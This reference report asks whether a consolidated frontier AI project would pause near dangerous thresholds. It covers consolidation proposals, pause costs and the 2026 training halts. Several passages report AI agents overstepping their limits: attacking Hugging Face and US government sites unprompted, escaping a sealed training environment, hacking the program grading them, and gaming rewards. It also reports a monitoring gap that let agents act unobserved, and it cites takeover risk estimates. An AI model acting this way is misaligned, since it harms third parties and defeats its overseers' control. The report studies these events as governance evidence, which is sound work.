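# Would a Consolidated Frontier AI Project Pause Near Dangerous Thresholds?

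## The argument that a project without rivals could stop

Frontier AI development means building AI models more capable than any that exist. Developers do this mostly by training models on huge quantities of data, which involves running large clusters of specialised chips for months. For the past decade or so, more computing power has reliably produced better models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of a single frontier training run at $10–100 million and expected it to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held, with the cluster costing around ten times as much as the run. Hardly anyone can pay that, and the leading developers in 2026 are a few American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts US models about seven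 months ahead of those from China, the next most advanced country.

Many of the people developing frontier AI believe it could end in catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control over the systems. Some say they would go more slowly if their competitors did too. These concerns have led to proposals for a consolidated project, in which one organisation, run by one or more states, does all the frontier AI development within its members' territory. Advocates expect it to guard its models better against theft and share the benefits more widely. They also argue that a project without rivals could pause. A pause here is a deliberate halt to work that raises frontier capability, lasting for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

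### National, allied and global projects

The best-known national proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of cognitive work. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading companies and a high-priority claim on supplies, but it did not ask for work outside the programme to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the fuller case, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The government could possibly use the Defense Production Act to take up so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train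 at the frontier, though lawyers dispute how far that statute reaches.

An allied project would pool the efforts of several friendly states. The research organisation Forethought sketches one in detail, modelled on the international satellite consortium Intelsat, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as those on the aims built into the models, the release of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and deployment, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of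 the founders. The paper's examples of major decisions don't include a halt to training, so Washington could apparently order or refuse one alone, although every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

The global form of the argument goes furthest. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would make cloud providers refuse any outside training run above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Inside the facility, researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and expand slowly if they succeeded. If they failed, the consortium "would stop building and wait for new evidence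 and breakthroughs". The paper sets aside the plan's political feasibility.

### The argument in steps

The case for expecting restraint from such a project runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers say they would slow down if rivals were not ready to overtake them.
2. Consolidation removes the rivals.
3. So a consolidated project would pause when warning signs appeared.

Several authors make versions of this argument. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, expect that a global cap on computing power would let MAGIC do its research without getting locked into a race. Belfield argues that an allied partnership with a clear lead would feel less pressure to hurry and could take the proper time for security and testing. Forethought sees the chance to pause as one of the main attractions of a monopoly, because a developer that could stop for even a few months now and then would gain a great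 deal during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and capabilities climb very fast.

### What developers say about their rivals

The first step has a good deal of evidence behind it, nearly all of it testimony.

Anthropic gave up a promise to stop and cited its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive, giving part of the reasoning, had told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". By July, Anthropic's *Responsible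 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) included an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

In the same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI put this more bluntly in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability without necessarily halting it. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief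 scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for a change of mind. Since about the summer, AI's growing ability to build its own successors had sped up progress drastically. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei proposes a three-part plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company, a step Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it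 well.

The other company heads responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

The agreement is striking because it comes from people who compete so hard, and Altman backed his words by ruling out a stock-market listing that year, saying OpenAI had too much safety work to do. But the endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, while legislators were calling for a crackdown, and Berkowitz suggests that volunteering for restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules written by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government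 and said that a refusal would show their position was a bid for favourable regulation. Most of the testimony is also about what people would do without rivals, a situation none of them has ever worked in, although OpenAI did halt training in 2026 while its competitors were still active.

The testimony is also much better evidence that a project without rivals would slow down than that it would pause. Amodei explicitly says that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and someone can sincerely want a slower race and still oppose a stop.

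### How far consolidation removes rivals

How well the second step holds depends heavily on which of the three forms the project takes. A global monopoly with working enforcement would have no rivals. An allied project would end competition only among its members, and a national project only within its own country. Both would still face China, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Finke's figure for the lead is about seven months, which is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. A project confined to the United States and its allies would therefore need either a wider lead or an agreement with Beijing.

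Consolidation might widen the lead by putting all the members' chips behind one effort. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists reasons it might not: China could respond by centralising its own development, and a single Western project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Teams inside the project might also race each other. Some of the competition that consolidation would end is useful, because companies that want to look more responsible than their competitors have reason to publish safety research and look for flaws in each other's systems.

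Belfield, who favours an allied project, compares it with private and national projects on seven properties. Belfield ranks the national project last for avoiding harmful race dynamics, behind even today's competing companies, because other states may see it as a threat and race in response. The ranking is Belfield's judgement and is not based on measurement. Still, it comes from someone who thinks the right kind of consolidation would reduce racing.

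### Being able to stop and choosing to

Even if the project has no rivals, the third step does not follow, because being able to pause does not mean that the project would. Most of the advocates whose work the argument draws on are more careful. Forethought writes of breathing space and an ability to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse urges the leaders of a government project to keep the option of abandoning a fast push to AGI, and recommends pause protocols, which would be unnecessary if monopoly guaranteed restraint. Hausenloy and colleagues write that MAGIC "would stop", but as part of the mandate they would give it. They do not explain what would make member governments keep to that mandate once stopping required large sacrifices.

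Consolidation would also change who decides. The people who say they continue only because of competition are company heads and researchers. In a consolidated project, the decision would pass at least partly to presidents, legislatures and boards of national representatives, whose reasons for continuing may have little to do with market share. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, his sincerity is poor evidence of how a defence department would behave.

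A sharper objection, in Forethought's 2024 analysis, is that consolidation could make a pause less likely. On the usual reasoning, a country far ahead of its rival can ease off later, so speeding up now may even reduce racing overall. But a government that centralises development in order to reach AGI before China has to justify the project to the public and the legislature on those terms. After ministers and officials have spent years explaining why the country must win, slowing down at the crucial moment may be politically harder than it would have been for a scattered private industry, even if the lead is larger. The USCC recommendation shows how easily this could happen, since racing is part of the programme's stated purpose.

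Forethought offers this as a possibility in what it calls a rough research note, and cites no case of it. The objection seems strong against a national project, but it has less force against a global one, where the rival country would be a member. Overall, Forethought concludes that the effects of centralising are very unclear and probably bad on balance, mainly because one project would concentrate so much power.

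### The pause condition

A simple inequality helps to keep the different pressures apart. It is a shorthand devised for this reference, and none of the works cited uses it. The people in charge pause when

Δp × L > B + K + R

The left side is the value they place on a pause. Δp is how much they believe the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe, assuming nobody else continues the dangerous work in the meantime, and L is the loss they would count if the catastrophe happened. The right side is what they lose by pausing. B stands for the benefits the pause delays, such as new medicines and economic growth. K is the disruption from stopping itself, including idle data centres, departing staff, broken schedules and political embarrassment. R is whatever they lose because a rival keeps going, including market share, strategic position, and any safety the pause fails to provide because the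 rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

The decision-makers estimate every term themselves. A catastrophe therefore adds little to their L if it mostly harms people whose welfare they disregard, and they leave any danger they do not believe in out of Δp.

In a hypothetical example, L is 100 units and the deciders believe that a six-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 3% to 2%, so the pause is worth 1 unit to them. If B is 0.4, K is 0.3 and R is 0.5, the downsides of pausing total 1.2 units, and they continue. Without a rival, R drops out, the total falls to 0.7, and they pause. Proponents of consolidation have this case in mind. But if the evidence were less clear and the deciders thought a pause would cut the probability by only half a percentage point, it would be worth 0.5 units to them, which is less than 0.7, and they would continue even without a rival.

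Removing the rival changes the decision only when Δp × L is above B + K but not above B + K + R. If it is lower, the project continues with or without a rival, and if it is higher, the developer would have paused even during a race. The testimony from 2026 shows that many people inside the companies think R is large. It does not show that B and K are small, and Amodei opens his essay by recalling a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

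Consolidation can at best remove R. It does not by itself raise Δp or L, and Forethought's objection is in effect that a project founded to win a race would have a larger K. The following sections treat R as zero, as if no competitor existed anywhere. This assumption is generous to the argument, because in practice any national or allied project would have a competitor some months behind, and R would not be zero.

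## What a pause consists of and what it costs to maintain

A frontier developer trains new models, uses finished ones to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and releases some to the public. An order to pause could cover any of these activities, and the dangers it prevents depend on which ones it covers.

### Four things a project can halt

The narrowest halt covers one training run. A model usually learns from text in a long first phase, then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Stopping a run makes sense when the model starts to pick up bad habits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February in which staff saw a model gaming its rewards and went back to a copy saved three days earlier. But other models may be learning the same habits from the same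 tasks. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which proposes a halt when a model fails a danger test, would therefore stop work on similar models too, though it leaves open how to measure similarity.

Halting all frontier training prevents more capable models from appearing, but existing models stay as dangerous as they were. People can still steal or misuse them, and they can still do harm during testing. A halt to training alone would not have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, in which its models got into real computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests.

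A project could also stop using its best models for AI research. This matters most to people who fear an intelligence explosion, because it interrupts the process that would drive one. It also gives a model with bad aims less opportunity to sabotage research or pass those aims to its successor. Human researchers could still train new models, but more slowly. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 list of things to pause covers development, deployment, access to similar models already released, and the publication of related research, but not the use of models for AI research. AI systems did far less of that research at the time.

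Withholding a model from the public keeps it away from criminals and gives defenders time to prepare. But the project's internal models keep getting more capable, so this is not a pause in the strict sense, and it can increase the risk of concentrated power. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that a growing gap between a company's internal models and those available to the public could concentrate power in that company. With a consolidated project, the gap would be between the project and everyone else.

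### How a halt would proceed

Someone has to order a pause, and it helps to decide beforehand what happens if the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for single activities. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff are therefore expected to stop when they are unsure, but the rule applies to one job in a data centre, and halting a whole programme would take someone with much more authority.

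Engineers then save a checkpoint, a copy of the model plus whatever training needs to resume from the same point. Developers save checkpoints during long runs anyway, which is how Anthropic could go back three days. So stopping a run destroys little finished work. But the checkpoint of a dangerous model is itself dangerous, and Alaga and Schuett want the developer to isolate the model and guard it more closely against theft.

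A pause frees up chips, which can be used to run finished models for customers (inference) or for safety research. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers should plan ahead for this by lining up other projects for the idle chips and by not promising release dates.

The staff need other work too, or some of them will leave. Anthropic reassigned staff in a similar way in the spring of 2026, before the incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for a while to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. These people had urgent work and knew what would end the reassignment. It would be harder to keep thousands of specialists through a halt with no defined end.

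Someone must also check that capability work has stopped. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can now, or will soon be able to, verify how much computing power a developer uses and how it divides that power between training and inference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) outlines a fuller system called a Compute Pause Button. Regulators would limit the computation in any training run, chips with built-in caps would block larger runs, and auditors would check the logs for any that got through. Not all of this hardware is ready. A consolidated project would have fewer sites to inspect than a competitive industry, but it would be inspecting itself unless it let outsiders in.

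The restart is likely to be piecemeal. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds. In August 2026, Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning after several weeks but kept some high-risk training tasks closed until staff could review them by hand. That month, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run and using smaller ones to test its safeguards. Tighter controls also keep costing money after the restart. OpenAI estimates its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

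### The AI Futures Project's four options

A halt of this kind is one way to limit capability. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a full pause and three looser regimes. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The plan is designed for competing American companies under federal regulation, and some of it would work differently in a single project.

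Under a **full pause**, companies could use their computing power only to run inference for outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. This rule is easy to state and fairly easy to enforce, because any training is a violation. The group thinks the US government could impose it with little preparation, but sees it as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

Companies would devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving no more than 5% for work on capabilities. Auditors with access to the companies' internal systems would check the split. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models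 would pay for all of the work and give its competitors the benefits. The group would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it as the rules were shown to work.

That incentive depends on having competitors. A project without any would lose no advantage over rivals by publishing its capability research, so the rule would no longer discourage such research, although outsiders could still read the results and object. A consolidated project would need auditors to judge the content of the research, which the group was trying to spare them.

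Under a nine-month lag, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with minimum shares, this allows faster progress at first and slower progress later, when the danger is probably greater. The lag would have the most effect if AI was dramatically speeding up AI research and little otherwise, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the group thinks they could learn to do so.

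Under a monthly risk cap, independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. A company could continue as long as it showed that its work was safe enough. The group considers this the best regime if done well, but warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could abuse a system based on judgement.

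The 1% comes from an illustrative calculation. The group supposes that going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut this risk to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Split among three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month. (If their risks are independent, three companies at 1% a month each reach 40% in about 17 months.) The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

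A single project under the same cap would accumulate a risk of about 16% over those 17 months, because there would be one developer instead of three. With no need to stay ahead of China, there would also be no reason to accept a cap as loose as 1%. This lower risk is probably the clearest benefit of consolidation in the four options, though it depends on assessors who can resist pressure from the only developer.

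### What leaks through a pause

Training can stop completely while the ingredients of the next model go on improving.

The AI Futures Project accepts that researchers would keep thinking of ways to run models more efficiently even during a full pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that such improvements in algorithms steadily lower the computation needed for a given capability. A limit on the size of training runs therefore weakens every year unless someone tightens it.

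A developer that expects a pause can also generate large amounts of training data beforehand and use it afterwards. It could keep generating data during the pause, because much of reinforcement learning consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary inference on the chips. An outside firm could pose as a customer, have the model attempt thousands of problems, grade the answers and sell them back to the developer. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

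Safety research also advances capability, because the same findings often make a model both more reliable and more useful. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of computing power reserved for safety adds as much to capability as another 5% spent on capability would. That would double the effective capability budget from 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured this effect.

Of the ways AI progress could continue during a pause, the growing stock of chips may be the most dangerous. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued through a pause, training would resume on much more powerful hardware. The largest site would be about 1.8 times as powerful after six months and more than three times as powerful after a year.

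A pause that lets chip production continue for several years could make a later intelligence explosion much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines an AI Futures Project proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China stop software progress in about 2030 but keep building chips. The total stock of computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run about 25 times faster than it would have without the extra chips. An explosion that might have taken a year would take about two weeks. Banned algorithms would also have accumulated in public, where anyone who broke the agreement could use them.

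Plan A's remedy is to let each side destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept authorising them. Forethought doubts that either side could detect a violation and respond within days. It doubts even more that a government would destroy the other side's data centres, since doing so would mean losing its own. The government would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild.

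A worldwide project without rivals would face no risk of a foreign government breaking the deal. It could still decide to restart too fast, for example after a change of leadership, and no rival could shut it down. Forethought leans towards halting chip production and data centre construction instead, and letting capability rise slowly through software. But extra computing power may be a safer way to improve models than better software, because developers can use it for large models whose reasoning people can read. Halting construction would also spread the cost of the pause to chipmakers, builders and power companies.

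### What an idle cluster costs

The running cost of a pause comes mostly from expensive equipment losing value. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs its owner $10,000 a year if it lasts four years and $5,000 a year if it lasts eight. By the same arithmetic, a $100 billion cluster that lasts five years loses about $55 million a day, or $10 billion in six months, whether or not anyone uses it.

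More detailed figures produce almost the same estimate. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost at about $8.5 billion, including the cost of capital and the construction cost spread over the life of the equipment. At Epoch's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its typical rate of use, switching off the chips would save about $0.6 billion a year in power, or 7% of the total. The project would save nothing if its contract charged for power whether or not it was used.

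For $100 billion, a project could build about 2.6 gigawatts on these terms. The table shows the cost of leaving the cluster idle, minus the savings on power. The last column assumes that three quarters of the chips do work worth their full cost.

| Working life of the chips | Cost per day, all idle | Six months, all idle | Six months, a quarter idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $89 million | $16.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
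| Epoch AI's central case | $57 million | $10.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 7 years | $46 million | $8.4 billion | $2.1 billion |

Investors disagree sharply about which row is right. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) finds that cloud companies have retired AI chips after about seven to nine years, though the companies assume six in their accounts and sceptics say three. Zeoli also argues that a chip earns most of its money early in its life. If so, a pause that began just after a new cluster opened would cost more than any of these averages suggest.

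Which column applies makes a bigger difference, and that depends a good deal on preparation. The AI Futures Project thinks that countries attempting an international pause without preparation might have to shut down most of their chips, because they would have no quicker way to be sure nobody was training. With working inspections, the same chips could keep serving customers. On these figures, verifying what the chips are doing could save nearly $8 billion over six months on a single $100 billion cluster.

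There also have to be enough customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, about $54 million a day, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Research was about four fifths of this spending, so customer use would have to grow about fivefold to fill all of that capacity with paying work. The cost of serving customers had grown 135% in a year, and at that rate a fivefold increase would take nearly two years. Price cuts would attract more use, and safety research could use some of the spare capacity, but it seems optimistic to expect that three quarters of the chips could be switched to work worth their full cost within a few months.

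A project that rents its chips may have to keep paying for them during a pause. Anthropic has promised cloud providers at least $475 billion, much of which it owes regardless of how much computing it uses, while many of its customers can leave at short notice. A consolidated project would be less likely to lose customers, because they would have no better model to switch to. It could also negotiate the right to end its leases early. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes an Anthropic contract with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month that either side can end with 90 days' notice, which would limit the loss to about $3.75 billion. But a project that gave up its chips would have to find others before it could restart, which some governments might consider an advantage.

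Staff pay adds less. If a project employed 3,000 researchers and engineers at an average cost of $1 million a year (an assumption for scale only), six months of pay would come to $1.5 billion, much of which would fund useful safety work. The investigation done during a pause may cost far less. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4–15 million on computing to investigate its models' attack on another company, less than the cost of leaving the $100 billion cluster idle for a day.

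In the pause condition, these sums are part of K, the disruption from stopping. Suppose K were $10 billion and nothing else weighed against a six-month pause. If the people in charge believed the pause would cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would be worth the money to them if they valued the loss from a catastrophe at more than $1 trillion. If they believed it would cut the probability by 0.01 percentage points, they would have to value that loss at more than $100 trillion.

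## The training halts of 2026 and what they show

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026, with competitors close behind and no agreement that they would stop too. The US government also made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. Nobody has run a frontier project without rivals, so these halts are probably the best available evidence of what makes a developer stop and what lets it resume.

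### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI later disabled, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

OpenAI immediately stopped its riskiest work. In its statement of 18 August, it describes halting all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to harden its research systems, attack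 them to find weaknesses, and monitor more of the work.

The public learned about most of this afterwards. OpenAI staff had mentioned at a security conference in early August that testing was slowing down, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. But the two-week pause came out only on 18 August, and OpenAI's statement put it in the past tense. (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that day that the company "would pause", which seems to be a misreading.)

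OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point. The company restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Neither statement gives a start date for the hold, which lasted at least ten days and perhaps more than a month. Smaller runs continued throughout. In a newsletter, OpenAI stressed that the hold was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

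OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity. A company with that shortage can find paying work for most of the chips freed by a training pause, so the pause probably hurt OpenAI mainly by delaying its research.

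The new monitoring may slow work more than the halts did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors. A developer with a fixed stock of chips that monitored all its inference could therefore do about 83% as much work as before, which over a year is like losing two months. OpenAI's two halts of reinforcement learning and frontier training in 2026 lasted about 20 days in total. The loss would be smaller if some work needed no monitoring, and OpenAI says the overhead varies widely between jobs.

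### How Astra crossed the "Critical" threshold

While OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack, one of its upcoming models, Astra, was approaching a danger threshold the company had set for itself.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before any model came near the levels it describes. The version of the *Preparedness Framework* cited here bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the level above, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

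So the framework allows OpenAI to keep training a model that reaches Critical, and to sell it, if the safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's August statements do not name the person or body that ordered the pauses.

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for a firmer result, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety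 research given priority. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. This is a fairly good record for a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself and had to apply while competing with other developers.

The delay was short, though. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same document, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and gave some of the evidence:

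- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off. Astra never did.
- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest.
- Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

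OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), 27 days after it first said the model might be Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research. But OpenAI decided which results were good enough, and a word as vague as "sufficiently" gives a lot of discretion to a company that is waiting to sell the product.

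OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. It had good reasons: its monitoring had not covered all the training and inference in which models used tools, and the changes it described would add safeguards. But a developer is not strongly bound by a threshold that it can rewrite once it gets there. Anthropic's promise to pause had lasted only until February, when the company replaced the policy. A consolidated project that wrote its own thresholds could revise them just as easily, unless it needed someone else's consent.

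### The September halt

On 25 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's October account, attributes the halt to a research model getting limited internet access from an environment that should have been sealed off. The first reports pointed to a different trigger. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) noted that the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Both events may have contributed.

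OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again in future. Three days later, it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next version, seven weeks later.

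OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the halt became public, but did not announce the restart until 23 October. After the July attack, it had closed many connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some open for services such as logging and authentication. Teams of AI agents that OpenAI had assigned to try to break out of its training environments found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and decided to keep frontier training off the internet until it considers its safeguards strong enough.

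This makes the August restart look premature. OpenAI had spent weeks securing its systems before it resumed its largest run on 28 August. Four weeks later, it had to stop again because a model had got online, and it then found that nearly every connection it had left open was unsafe. OpenAI deserves credit for investigating and publishing what it found, and the conditions for the October restart were stricter. But nothing in its statements suggests that anyone outside the company had to approve either restart.

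On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

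### The government's order to Anthropic

The US Commerce Department had already shown that a government could take frontier models out of use. On 12 June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order on model access disclaims any licensing requirement.

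The order is evidence that a government will restrict its own country's leading models even when a foreign rival is several months behind, though a withdrawal falls short of a full pause. The government did not need to own or merge the companies to impose the restriction.

Anthropic and its customers bore most of the burden of the June order. If the government had been running the project, officials would have had to interrupt their own programme and explain to the legislature why it had become unsafe. The order is therefore better evidence for giving an independent regulator power over developers than for expecting a government project to restrain itself.

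### What carries over to a project without rivals

A developer can pause despite competition, although Leo Gao said in July that nobody would stop alone. In August, Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News reported. OpenAI apparently decided that stopping was worthwhile even though R, the losses to rivals in the pause condition, was above zero. All else equal, a project without rivals would find the same decision easier.

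However, R was probably small in these cases. A leading developer gives up little by stopping for one or two weeks. Anthropic had also halted reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, probably at around the same time, so OpenAI did not stop while all its competitors carried on as usual.

Continuing to train would also have been risky for OpenAI. Its models had attacked another company, legislators were demanding a slowdown, and a second attack during uninterrupted training would have been very hard to defend. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Stopping for a few days may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest, whatever its leaders believed about catastrophe. If so, the halts are weak evidence that a developer would pause when doing so meant giving up something it badly wanted.

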